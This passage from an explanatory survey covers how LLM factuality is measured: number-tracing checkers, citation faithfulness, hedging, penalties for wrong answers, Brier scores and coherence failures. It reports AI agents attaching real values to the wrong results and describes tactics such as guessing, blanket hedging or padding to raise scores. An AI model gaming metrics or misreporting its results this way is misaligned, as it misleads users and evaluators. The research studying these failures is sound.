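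People labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. Of these, 211 were reported results rather than settings or extraction errors, and 53 of the 211 lacked support. Six of the 53 had no source in the files, and the other 47 were real values attached to the wrong thing. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample, these misattributed values made up 81% of unsupported numbers. One paper gave a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that value came from the baseline the method was meant to beat. Another presented 1.57 as a result when the matching entry was a time in seconds.

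Searching the files for the number is therefore a poor test. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported results.

The researchers' own checker compares the words around a number in the paper (*C*) with the labels and file names around the same number in the results (*E*):

score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The numerator counts the words that the two sets share. The denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that overlap with everything. The checker then repeats the calculation with up to ten nearby values in place of the real one. It certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all the substitutes. For example, one paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits, and a results file had 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The score was 0.38, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported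 a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker rejected the number.

The researchers compared several methods on 129 results they had not used for tuning. People had judged 94 of the results traceable.

| Method | Accepted | Correctly accepted | Share of traceable results found |
|---|---|---|---|
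| Number appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 1.00 |
| Embedding similarity | 21 | 20 | 0.21 |
| Word-matching checker | 57 | 51 | 0.54 |
| LLM verifier | 102 | 91 | 0.97 |
| Checker and LLM agree | 52 | 51 | 0.54 |

The embedding baseline replaces the word-overlap score with the cosine between vectors. To be correct about as often as the checker, it needed a threshold so strict that it found only 21% of the traceable results. The researchers explain that meaning in these files depends on exact labels, such as whether a name ends in "mean" or "std" (standard deviation). They used a small model, MiniLM, so a stronger one might do better.

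The LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, found nearly all the traceable results. But across the full set of labelled results, it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. The checker accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported ones. The two methods work best together, since only one of the 52 results both accepted was wrong.

The checker's rejections are much less reliable than its acceptances. In the held-out test sample, people judged 19 of the 31 rejected results to be traceable. A score that counted every rejection as an error would therefore penalize many papers for traceable results.

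The choice of which numbers to check also matters. The benchmark's LLM judge gave Claude Opus 5.5 about the same average integrity score as OpenAI's second-best agent, but the word-matching checker certified 63% of the OpenAI agent's numbers and only 14% of Opus 5.5's. The researchers suggest this may be because the judge examines a few headline results, which Opus 5.5 tends to report correctly, while the checker examines every number it can extract.

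### What a perfect score leaves open

Accurate citations may not cover the fact that the user asked for. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer attaches two citations to the word "novel" and three to the title, but none to "three months". All five could be accurate without helping the reader check how long the coma lasted. If accurate, they would also raise the average, much as repeated claims raise factual precision.

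The source itself may be wrong. If links 2 and 3 in Answer A led to an advertisement stating that the drug works for children, all three links would support the words before them, and A's citation accuracy would rise from 1/3 to 1 even though nobody had tested the drug on children. A source can also be out of date, which the section on applicability covers.

The last question in the opening table was whether the system used the source. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. For example, a model might answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a page that confirms it. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have produced it from training and then found a page that agreed. The citation looks the same in both cases, so checking the page against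 the sentence can't distinguish them.

The researchers looked for signs of the second case in Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for in an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it into another document, where it supported nothing. They then asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document had been chosen at random, 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

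The paper's abstract describes this result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but that figure is a share of tests with planted phrases. The rate among ordinary citations could be much lower. The tests suggest that Command R+ often chose citations by matching words, but they don't show directly where its answers came from. The researchers say that finding out would require looking inside the model. The researchers also tested only one model, which is now more than two years old.

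A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to confirm that Berlin is Germany's capital, even if the model added it after generating the answer. Whether the model used the source matters more when the evidence changes. If a system answered from memory, correcting the cited page may not change its later answers.

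## Certainty, or how confidently a claim is made

A claim can have a good source and still mislead if the answer states it too firmly. The asthma source calls its result preliminary, but Answer A reports the 18% fall in attacks as settled and says flatly that the drug "works for children". Most of the scores described so far would not change if Answer A were worded more tentatively.

### Three meanings of confidence

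"Confidence" can mean the chance that a claim is true, the model's internal confidence in it, or the confidence its wording conveys, and all three can differ. Suppose a parent asks whether a drug will work in children, and 70% of similar drugs do. A model that answers "yes" in 95 of 100 attempts has an internal confidence of about 95%. If it then writes "the drug might work for children", many readers will take that as roughly a 50% chance. The wording is too cautious even though the model is internally overconfident.

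Researchers often estimate internal confidence by asking a model the same thing repeatedly. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several ways to do this for each claim in a long answer. One of the simplest is to generate *m* more answers to the same prompt and average how strongly they support the claim *s*:

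confidence(*s*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ η(*y*ⱼ, *s*)

Here *y*ⱼ is one of the extra answers, and η can be an inference model's estimate of the probability that *y*ⱼ entails *s*. This method did at least as well as more complex ones, such as turning each claim into a question and checking whether the model gives the same reply each time. Removing low-confidence claims also made long answers much more factual. But agreement between answers doesn't prove that a claim is true, since a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it every time.

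### How scores lose hedges

Suppose a later trial shows that the drug fails in children. "The drug works for children" is then false, and "Perhaps the drug works for children" is a hedged version of the same claim. The table shows the scores both receive from the methods in earlier sections, with "It is not known whether the drug works for children" as the reference for ROUGE-1.

| Score | Flat version | Hedged version |
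|---|---|---|
| Precision, if the splitter drops "perhaps" | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| Recall of the source's seven facts | 0/7 | 0/7 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The hedged version does slightly worse on ROUGE-1 because the word "perhaps" isn't in the reference.

Splitting a sentence into atomic claims can drop a hedge, because each claim carries one piece of information and a hedge often applies to the whole sentence. A program might split "Preliminary results suggest that the drug may cut attacks by 18%" into "There are preliminary results" and "The drug cuts attacks by 18%". The original sentence doesn't entail the second claim. A filter that compares each claim with its original sentence could remove that claim, but only if the filter is sensitive to words like "may". Metropolitansky and Larson's tests of restored context don't show how often splitting loses a hedge, because they cover every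 kind of missing context.

Keeping the hedge could let a writer raise precision by adding "may" to every doubtful statement. "The drug may work for children" is such a weak claim that a lenient checker could accept it on almost any evidence. To score the hedge properly, a checker would have to decide whether the evidence justifies that level of confidence.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, dealt with hedges by counting them separately. They sorted the claims in an answer into supported claims (*S*), refuted claims (*R*) and claims that express uncertainty (*U*), and reported two scores:

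factual accuracy = *S* / (*S* + *R*)

uncertain accuracy = warranted expressions of uncertainty / *U*

The model's uncertainty about a fact counted as warranted if the model gave a wrong answer to a short question about that fact, such as "When was the company founded?" Vague expressions of uncertainty, such as being unsure about someone's early life, did not count.

The researchers also trained models to express uncertainty. They checked the models' own answers and rewrote some of the refuted claims to admit ignorance, so that a wrong date of birth became "I am not sure when" the person was born. They trained each model on the rewritten answers, then trained it to prefer those answers to the originals and to versions that expressed doubt about correct claims. The table gives results for biographies.

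| Model | Factual accuracy | Uncertain accuracy | Incorrect claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 38.8% | – | 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted to admit uncertainty | 43.6% | 76.6% | 22.3 |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 65.4% | 80.7% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 51.9% | – | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted to admit uncertainty | 53.8% | 65.4% | 14.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 71.4% | 70.9% | 4.8 |

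Training removed most of the errors, while prompting alone removed far fewer. However, the trained models seem to have stated fewer correct facts. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that Llama's correct claims fell from about 22 per biography to about 12, although Yang and colleagues report that the answers stayed comprehensive overall. Both models are small and now old, so the scoring method is more interesting than the results.

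Factual accuracy leaves out every claim in *U*, so an answer that states one sure fact and expresses doubt about everything else scores 100%. Uncertain accuracy can expose this tactic if the model could have correctly stated the facts it expressed doubt about. On LongFact, fewer than half of the trained Llama's expressions of uncertainty counted as warranted.

### Why guessing pays

Language models often supply a date of birth instead of expressing uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers argue from four premises that models behave this way partly because of how developers score them.

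The first is that models have gaps in their knowledge that training can't entirely prevent. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that even with error-free text, the resulting model should make errors about facts that follow no pattern. Their proof compares producing a valid statement with judging whether a statement is valid:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

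The misclassification rate is how often the model's own probabilities would fail to separate valid statements from errors in a test set with equal shares of each. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures a form of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. |*V*| / |*E*| is also small for a birthday, which has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. When both terms are small, the model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

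The researchers also derive a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Errors are still not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never invent anything if it answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know."

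The second premise concerns scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Since *p* can't be negative, guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever there is any chance of being right.

The third is that most influential tests use this rule. In a review of ten tests chosen from popular leaderboards, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which grades answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

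The last premise is that developers use these scores to choose their data, methods and models. If so, they will tend to favour models that guess. Human raters' preference for confident answers, covered in a later section, may strengthen this tendency.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the argument. It illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or no answer. Developers often report only the share of correct answers, which the test's creators did not intend.

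| Model | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5-mini ranks below o4-mini on accuracy, although o4-mini made nearly four times as many errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, so the incentive to guess does not always determine which models a company releases. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says only that hallucinations persist "partly" because of the incentives in current evaluations.

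### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to deduct points for errors. An evaluator chooses a threshold *t*, which is how sure a model should be before it answers. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when this expected score is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right, *p*, exceeds the threshold, *t*.

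| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, and the later version corrects it to 3. An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error.

The researchers also want each question to include the scoring rule, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they are heavily penalized. When told in the SimpleQA prompts that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

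One experiment tested a simple safeguard on four models to see which scoring rules would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. Each cell shows the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
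|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under the usual rule, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, it helped every model. The middle column isn't directly comparable, because there the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain.

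The penalty also helped when the researchers didn't tell the models about it. With an unstated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and raised the other three models' scores too. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from penalizing errors, whether or not the models are told. Stating the penalty also lets an evaluator test one model at several thresholds. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. This is good evidence that they were overconfident.

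### Objections to the penalty

One objection is that no threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues agree that a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry. They reply that a stated threshold is fair to every model, even if the number is arbitrary. But people rarely state one. The parent who asked about the asthma drug did not say "answer only if you are 95% sure", and a good answer depends on recognising the stakes without being told. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with unstated rules are closer to ordinary use and could in principle measure this judgement.

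Some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. If a search finds nothing, the usual scoring rule still rewards a guess. This is the reply to another objection, that the problem will disappear as models become more accurate or search the web.

Several national exams have penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues say their proposal is new only in stating the rule in the prompt and adding penalties to the tests that developers already care about. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence if a dozen better-known tests still rewarded guessing.

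A penalty can also reward models for abstaining too often, and training described in a later section raised factuality scores by making models answer less. Finally, dividing responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves no category for hedged or imprecise answers, such as "probably" or "sometime in autumn". The researchers call this a "false trichotomy" but consider it better than classifying responses only as right or wrong.

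### One hundred questions, scored several ways

Suppose we ask two models 100 questions each. Model A gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B gets 35 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 60. The last column shows B's results if it guesses on those 60 and gets 30% of them right, for a total of 53 right and 47 wrong.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model B with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 40% | 35% | 53% |
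| Accuracy on attempted questions | 40% | 87.5% | 53% |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 40% | 50% | 53% |
| Right minus wrong | −20 | 30 | 6 |
| Right minus three times wrong | −140 | 20 | −88 |

Only accuracy on all questions ranks A above B. A developer can raise this score by making the model guess every time, as B's last column shows. Accuracy on attempted questions has the opposite weakness, because a model that answers only the surest of 100 questions and gets it right scores 100%.

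The harmonic mean prevents that trick, since the same model would score only 2%, but it still rewards some bad guesses. If a model has *c* right answers from *a* attempts at *n* questions, its score is

*F* = 2*c* / (*a* + *n*)

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator, so it raises the expected score whenever *p* is greater than *F* / 2. B has a score of 0.50, so it gains from any guess with more than a 25% chance of being right. This threshold is lower for weaker models, and a model with a score of 0.20 would gain from guesses with only an 11% chance.

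Scoring a model by right answers minus wrong answers is the same as setting a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so a model raises its expected score by answering at 51% confidence, even on a question about a child's medicine. This metric also ranks a model that never answers, which scores 0, above Model A, which scores −20. At a penalty of 9, Model B would also score below zero, because its accuracy on attempted questions is less than 90%.

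Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a 6,000-question test around a score of this kind. Their Omniscience Index runs from −100 to 100 and deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. A score of 0 means a model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above 0. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, matching or beating all but these three.

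The index can't distinguish a cautious model from one that knows a lot and guesses freely. A model with 5 right answers and no errors per 100 questions gets the same score as one with 52 right and 47 wrong. The average also hides differences between subjects. Models from three companies led in the test's six domains, and Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing a model for the subject at hand.

### The Brier score

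A model that can only answer or abstain has no way to report that it is 60% sure. An evaluator can instead ask for a probability with each claim. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between that probability, *q*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

cost = (*q* − *o*)²

The evaluator averages this cost over all the claims, and a lower average is better.

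| Stated probability | Cost if true | Cost if false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A confident falsehood costs nearly three times as much as a tentative one. The score is also *proper*, which means that a model gets the best expected result by stating the probability it really holds. If that probability is *p*, the expected cost of stating *q* is

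*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the squared term is smallest when *q* = *p*. If a model's confidence in a claim is 60%, its expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.39 for reporting 0.99. Squaring is essential because if the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and *o*, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and only 0.40 for reporting 1.

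The Brier score can also distinguish between two equally well calibrated models. Suppose half the claims in a test are true. One model gives every claim a probability of 0.5. Another gives 0.9 to half the claims, of which 90% are true, and 0.1 to the rest, of which 10% are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a reader decide what to believe. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09.

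Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. "Humanity's Last Exam", which introduces a set of 2,500 difficult questions, reports this measure and suggests that it gives some indication of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues disagree, and give two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, although everything it says is false. One that always answers correctly with 0% confidence never hallucinates, but has the worst possible calibration error.

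The Brier score also gives a perfect 0 to the model that is always wrong, because it measures how good the probabilities are and not whether the claims were worth making. Padding an answer can therefore improve its score. Suppose again that the drug turns out to fail in children, and Answer A gives each of its six claims a probability of 0.99. Its Brier score is 0.163. If A lowers the probability for the claim about children to 0.6, the score improves to 0.060. If A instead keeps every probability at 0.99 and repeats the year of the trial ten more times, the score improves almost as much, to 0.061.

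An evaluator also has to know whether each claim is true. When the parent asks, nobody knows whether the drug works for children, so that claim has no Brier score yet. Answer B's "not known" has no Brier score either, because B gives no probability.

### Whether uncertainty words track confidence

Most answers express doubt in words such as "probably", so an evaluator who wants a Brier score must first turn those words into numbers. This works only if a model uses each word at a fairly steady level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. They looked for consistency rather than agreement with human usage, so a model could write "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident.

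For each sentence in an answer, the researchers generated more answers to the same question and had a language model judge whether each one contradicted the sentence. They used the share of answers that did not contradict it as the answering model's internal confidence in the sentence. They then averaged the confidence scores of all sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think", and treated the average as the phrase's meaning for that model and dataset. They included sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

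The next step was to test how well these averages predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences. The table gives the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, for new questions from the same dataset and from other datasets.

| Model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 |

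The averages transferred less well to other datasets for every model, and GPT-5's error more than doubled. The confidence behind a phrase also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "I think" could signal more confidence in an easy quiz than in a hard one.

Different phrases also had similar meanings. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the phrases' averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, although the models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the narrowest spread, at 8%. This may partly explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's small errors in the table, since averages are easier to predict when they are close together.

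Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. But when Liu and Cohan removed the category for sentences without a hedge, it fell to 0.27, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.86 to 0.39. The correlation for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, stayed at about 0.78. For many models, the presence of a hedge is therefore more informative than the choice between "possibly" and "probably". An evaluator who converted "probably" to 0.7 for every model and subject would often misstate the model's confidence.

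## Coherence, when true claims add up to a false account

Most of the scores so far judge each claim alone and assume that the answer is as factual as its claims. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show that this independence assumption can fail in factual precision and citation recall. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* makes the same objection to factual recall, which also checks facts separately. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it reviewed for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

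An answer made of true claims can still merge two people into one, put events in the wrong order, suggest a false cause or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.

### Two people in one biography

Llama-2-13b-chat, a language model from 2023, wrote in a biography that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. Every claim in the biography has support on one of those pages, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, but a reader would think the swimmer died in his thirties.

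To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave models five Wikipedia passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography with citations. They then scored the biographies with D-FActScore, a version of FActScore that works in three steps:

1. Put two claims in the same group if a reader who knows nothing else would think they describe the same person.
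2. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
3. Check every claim in the group against that page alone.

D-FActScore is still the share of supported claims. If the swimmer's page supports seven of a biography's ten claims and the other man's page supports the remaining three, FActScore is 10/10 and D-FActScore is 7/10. D-FActScore does not penalize text that clearly distinguishes two people, because the claims about each person form a separate group. One such biography, about two men called Joseph F. Smith, scored 87% on both metrics.

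Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at telling people apart.

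An automatic version of D-FActScore was more lenient, with Llama scoring 86.4% on the same biographies. According to the paper's abstract, four open-source models scored over 10% lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore. But in the automatic tests on all 500 names, which used two prompts per model, only one of the eight results for those models had a gap that large, and the smallest gap was 2.3 points. The models are also old. The researchers chose names that are easy to confuse, so the gap should be smaller for ordinary biographies.

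D-FActScore needs evidence that someone has already sorted by person, as Wikipedia's editors have. A web search for a student with a common name may return a dozen pages that nobody has matched to individuals.

### Events in a false order

Suppose Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she then goes out with John. If a summary says she went out with John first, that seems to have provoked the violence, even though all three events happened. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) uses a similar story to introduce MontageLie, a test of whether evaluators notice this kind of reordering.

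GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made an ordered list of the events in each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, and a program shuffled each list. The model then wrote a new text from the shuffled events, with instructions to treat each one as the next thing that happened. It received the events one at a time, which stopped it from restoring the true order.

The researchers measured each shuffle by its inversions, the pairs of events that have changed places:

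shuffle degree = inversions / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2)

Here *n* is the number of events, and the denominator is the number of possible pairs. Moving the outing to the front of Amy's story reverses two of its three pairs, for a degree of 0.67. Each summary has four misleading versions, ranging from "easy" (0.80 to 0.90, with the order nearly reversed) to "extreme" (0.05 to 0.15, with the order nearly correct).

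People checked 200 of the misleading texts. At every level of difficulty, they judged that at least 96% had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events intact.

The table gives each evaluator's AUC-ROC, which is the chance that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen misleading one. Guessing gives 50%. The averages cover all four levels, and the last row is the researchers' own metric.

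| Evaluator | Easy | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole text at once* | | | |
| ROUGE (three versions) | 53.9–54.6 | 54.1–54.6 | 54.0–54.7 |
| Three LLM judges below 4B parameters | 49.4–51.1 | 49.7–50.5 | 49.7–50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.5 | 53.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.3 | 54.9 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.4 | 54.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.2 | 58.0 | 60.7 |
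| Qwen3 32B | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| *Sentence by sentence* | | | |
| SummaC-ZS | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 56.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| *Claim by claim* | | | |
| FActScore (GPT-4o-mini) | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| DoveScore (GPT-4o-mini) | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing at ranking true texts above misleading ones, and it gave high scores to both. The same model did much better when it read the whole text, though it still ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly.

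DoveScore restores some of the information that splitting removes. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as how many hearts an octopus has, and checks both kinds against the source. It then puts the correct events in order twice, once as the source has them and once as the answer does, and compares the two lists. The formula is

DoveScore = *α* × *S*ₑ × *S*ₒ + (1 − *α*) × *S*ₔ

where *α* is the share of facts that are events, *S*ₑ and *S*ₔ are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, and *S*ₒ is 1 minus the shuffle degree. An answer with eight events and two descriptions, all correct, has a FActScore of 1. If the shuffle degree is 0.5, its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6.

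The order check raised the average by 14.8 points over FActScore, but DoveScore scored only one point higher than GPT-4o-mini did by simply reading the whole text, and scored lower on the extreme level. DoveScore's main advantage over that simple reading is a separate score for order, from which an editor can tell what kind of fault to look for. The test is also narrow, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the misleading texts. These may not resemble the ones people write, and stronger models have appeared since.

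GAMUT, the benchmark in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics*, also checks order, though a wrong order may lower the score only slightly. A process with five required steps produces one check for each step and one for the sequence. An answer that includes all five steps but in the wrong order scores 5/6 (0.83) on these checks if the judge marks the sequence as missing. If the judge marks it as contradicted, GAMUT's penalty reduces the score to 3/7 (0.43).

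### A cause that the text only suggests

An answer can also mislead when its events are in the right order. In the first section's bridge example, a lorry hit the bridge the day before a closure long planned for repainting, and most readers would blame the lorry for the closure. *Anaphora and Discourse Structure*, a work of linguistics, accepts that people infer a relation between adjacent sentences. *Form and function*, a study of how wording affects causal inference, reviews evidence that readers prefer causal links and process them faster than other kinds. In a large collection of newspaper text, writers rarely marked causal links with a connective, so a splitter that looks for "because" would miss most of them.

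Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that even a strict logical check can't solve this. Their example is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." In logic, "and" means only that both things happened. Readers also infer that the fight came first and contributed to the decision, so the sentence misleads them if John had already made up his mind.

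Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list what readers would probably infer from a claim, then checking those inferences too. The claim's score would be the share of inferences that the evidence supports. In the bridge example, the list might include "the lorry damaged the bridge" and "the council closed it because of the damage", and the evidence would support neither. But the model might invent inferences that no reader would draw, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

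*SoK* accepts their argument as a real limit on formal methods but says it is weaker for arithmetic claims. It cites VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against filed accounts, which accepted none of 600 incorrect claims.

Leaving out a fact can mislead readers, just as placing two true facts together can. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between AI models, gives a judge all the atomic facts from a news article and the subset that survived a discussion. The judge decides whether the subset would give readers a significantly wrong understanding of the event. Even when many facts survive, losing a caveat or counterevidence can make them misleading. To use this check on the bridge answer, an evaluator would need a source that mentions the repainting.

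Research on vaccine news suggests how much harm such stories can do. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a paper that compared posts fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with misleading posts they had not flagged, such as a story reporting that a healthy young person had died after receiving the vaccine. The flagged posts were more persuasive to those who saw them, but far more people saw the unflagged ones. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the same paper, gives the estimated fall in intention to get vaccinated as 2.28 percentage points per user for unflagged posts and 0.05 for flagged ones. Some unflagged posts may have been inaccurate, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of true but misleading claims.

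### A conclusion that does not follow

Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that says Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the causal link between them is nonsense, and D-FActScore would not detect it.

Answer A makes a more plausible mistake of this kind with "so it works for children". Its five true claims make that conclusion more convincing, because a randomised trial of 412 patients sounds like good grounds for advice. If a later trial showed that the drug does work for children, Answer A's precision would rise from 5/6 to 6/6, even though the conclusion still wouldn't follow from the other five claims.

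In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) define a stricter standard for such cases. An answer is coherently factual if a reader can deduce each claim from the earlier claims, the question and a body of accepted facts. The usual standard, which they call independent factuality, tests each claim against the accepted facts alone. They don't define "deduce", because a step obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. The accepted facts also depend on the question, since a proof that √2 is irrational can't assume that result.

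One of their examples is a problem about four points on a straight line: (2, −5), (*p*, −14), (*p* + 2, −17) and (13, *q*). A model had to find *p* + *q*, and its answer had eight steps:

1. The slope is −3/2.
2. The slope is also −9/(*p* − 2).
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(*p* − 2).
4. So *p* = 8.
5. The slope is also (*q* + 5)/11.
6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (*q* + 5)/11.
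7. So *q* = −16.5.
8. So *p* + *q* = −8.5.

Step 7 fails to subtract 5. The correct value of *q* is −21.5, which makes the sum −13.5. An earlier filter that judged each claim separately removed the two false steps, but it also removed step 2, so "Setting these equal" in step 3 had only one slope to refer to. The remaining claims were all true, which made the answer independently factual, but it was no longer coherently factual because step 3 depended on the missing step 2.

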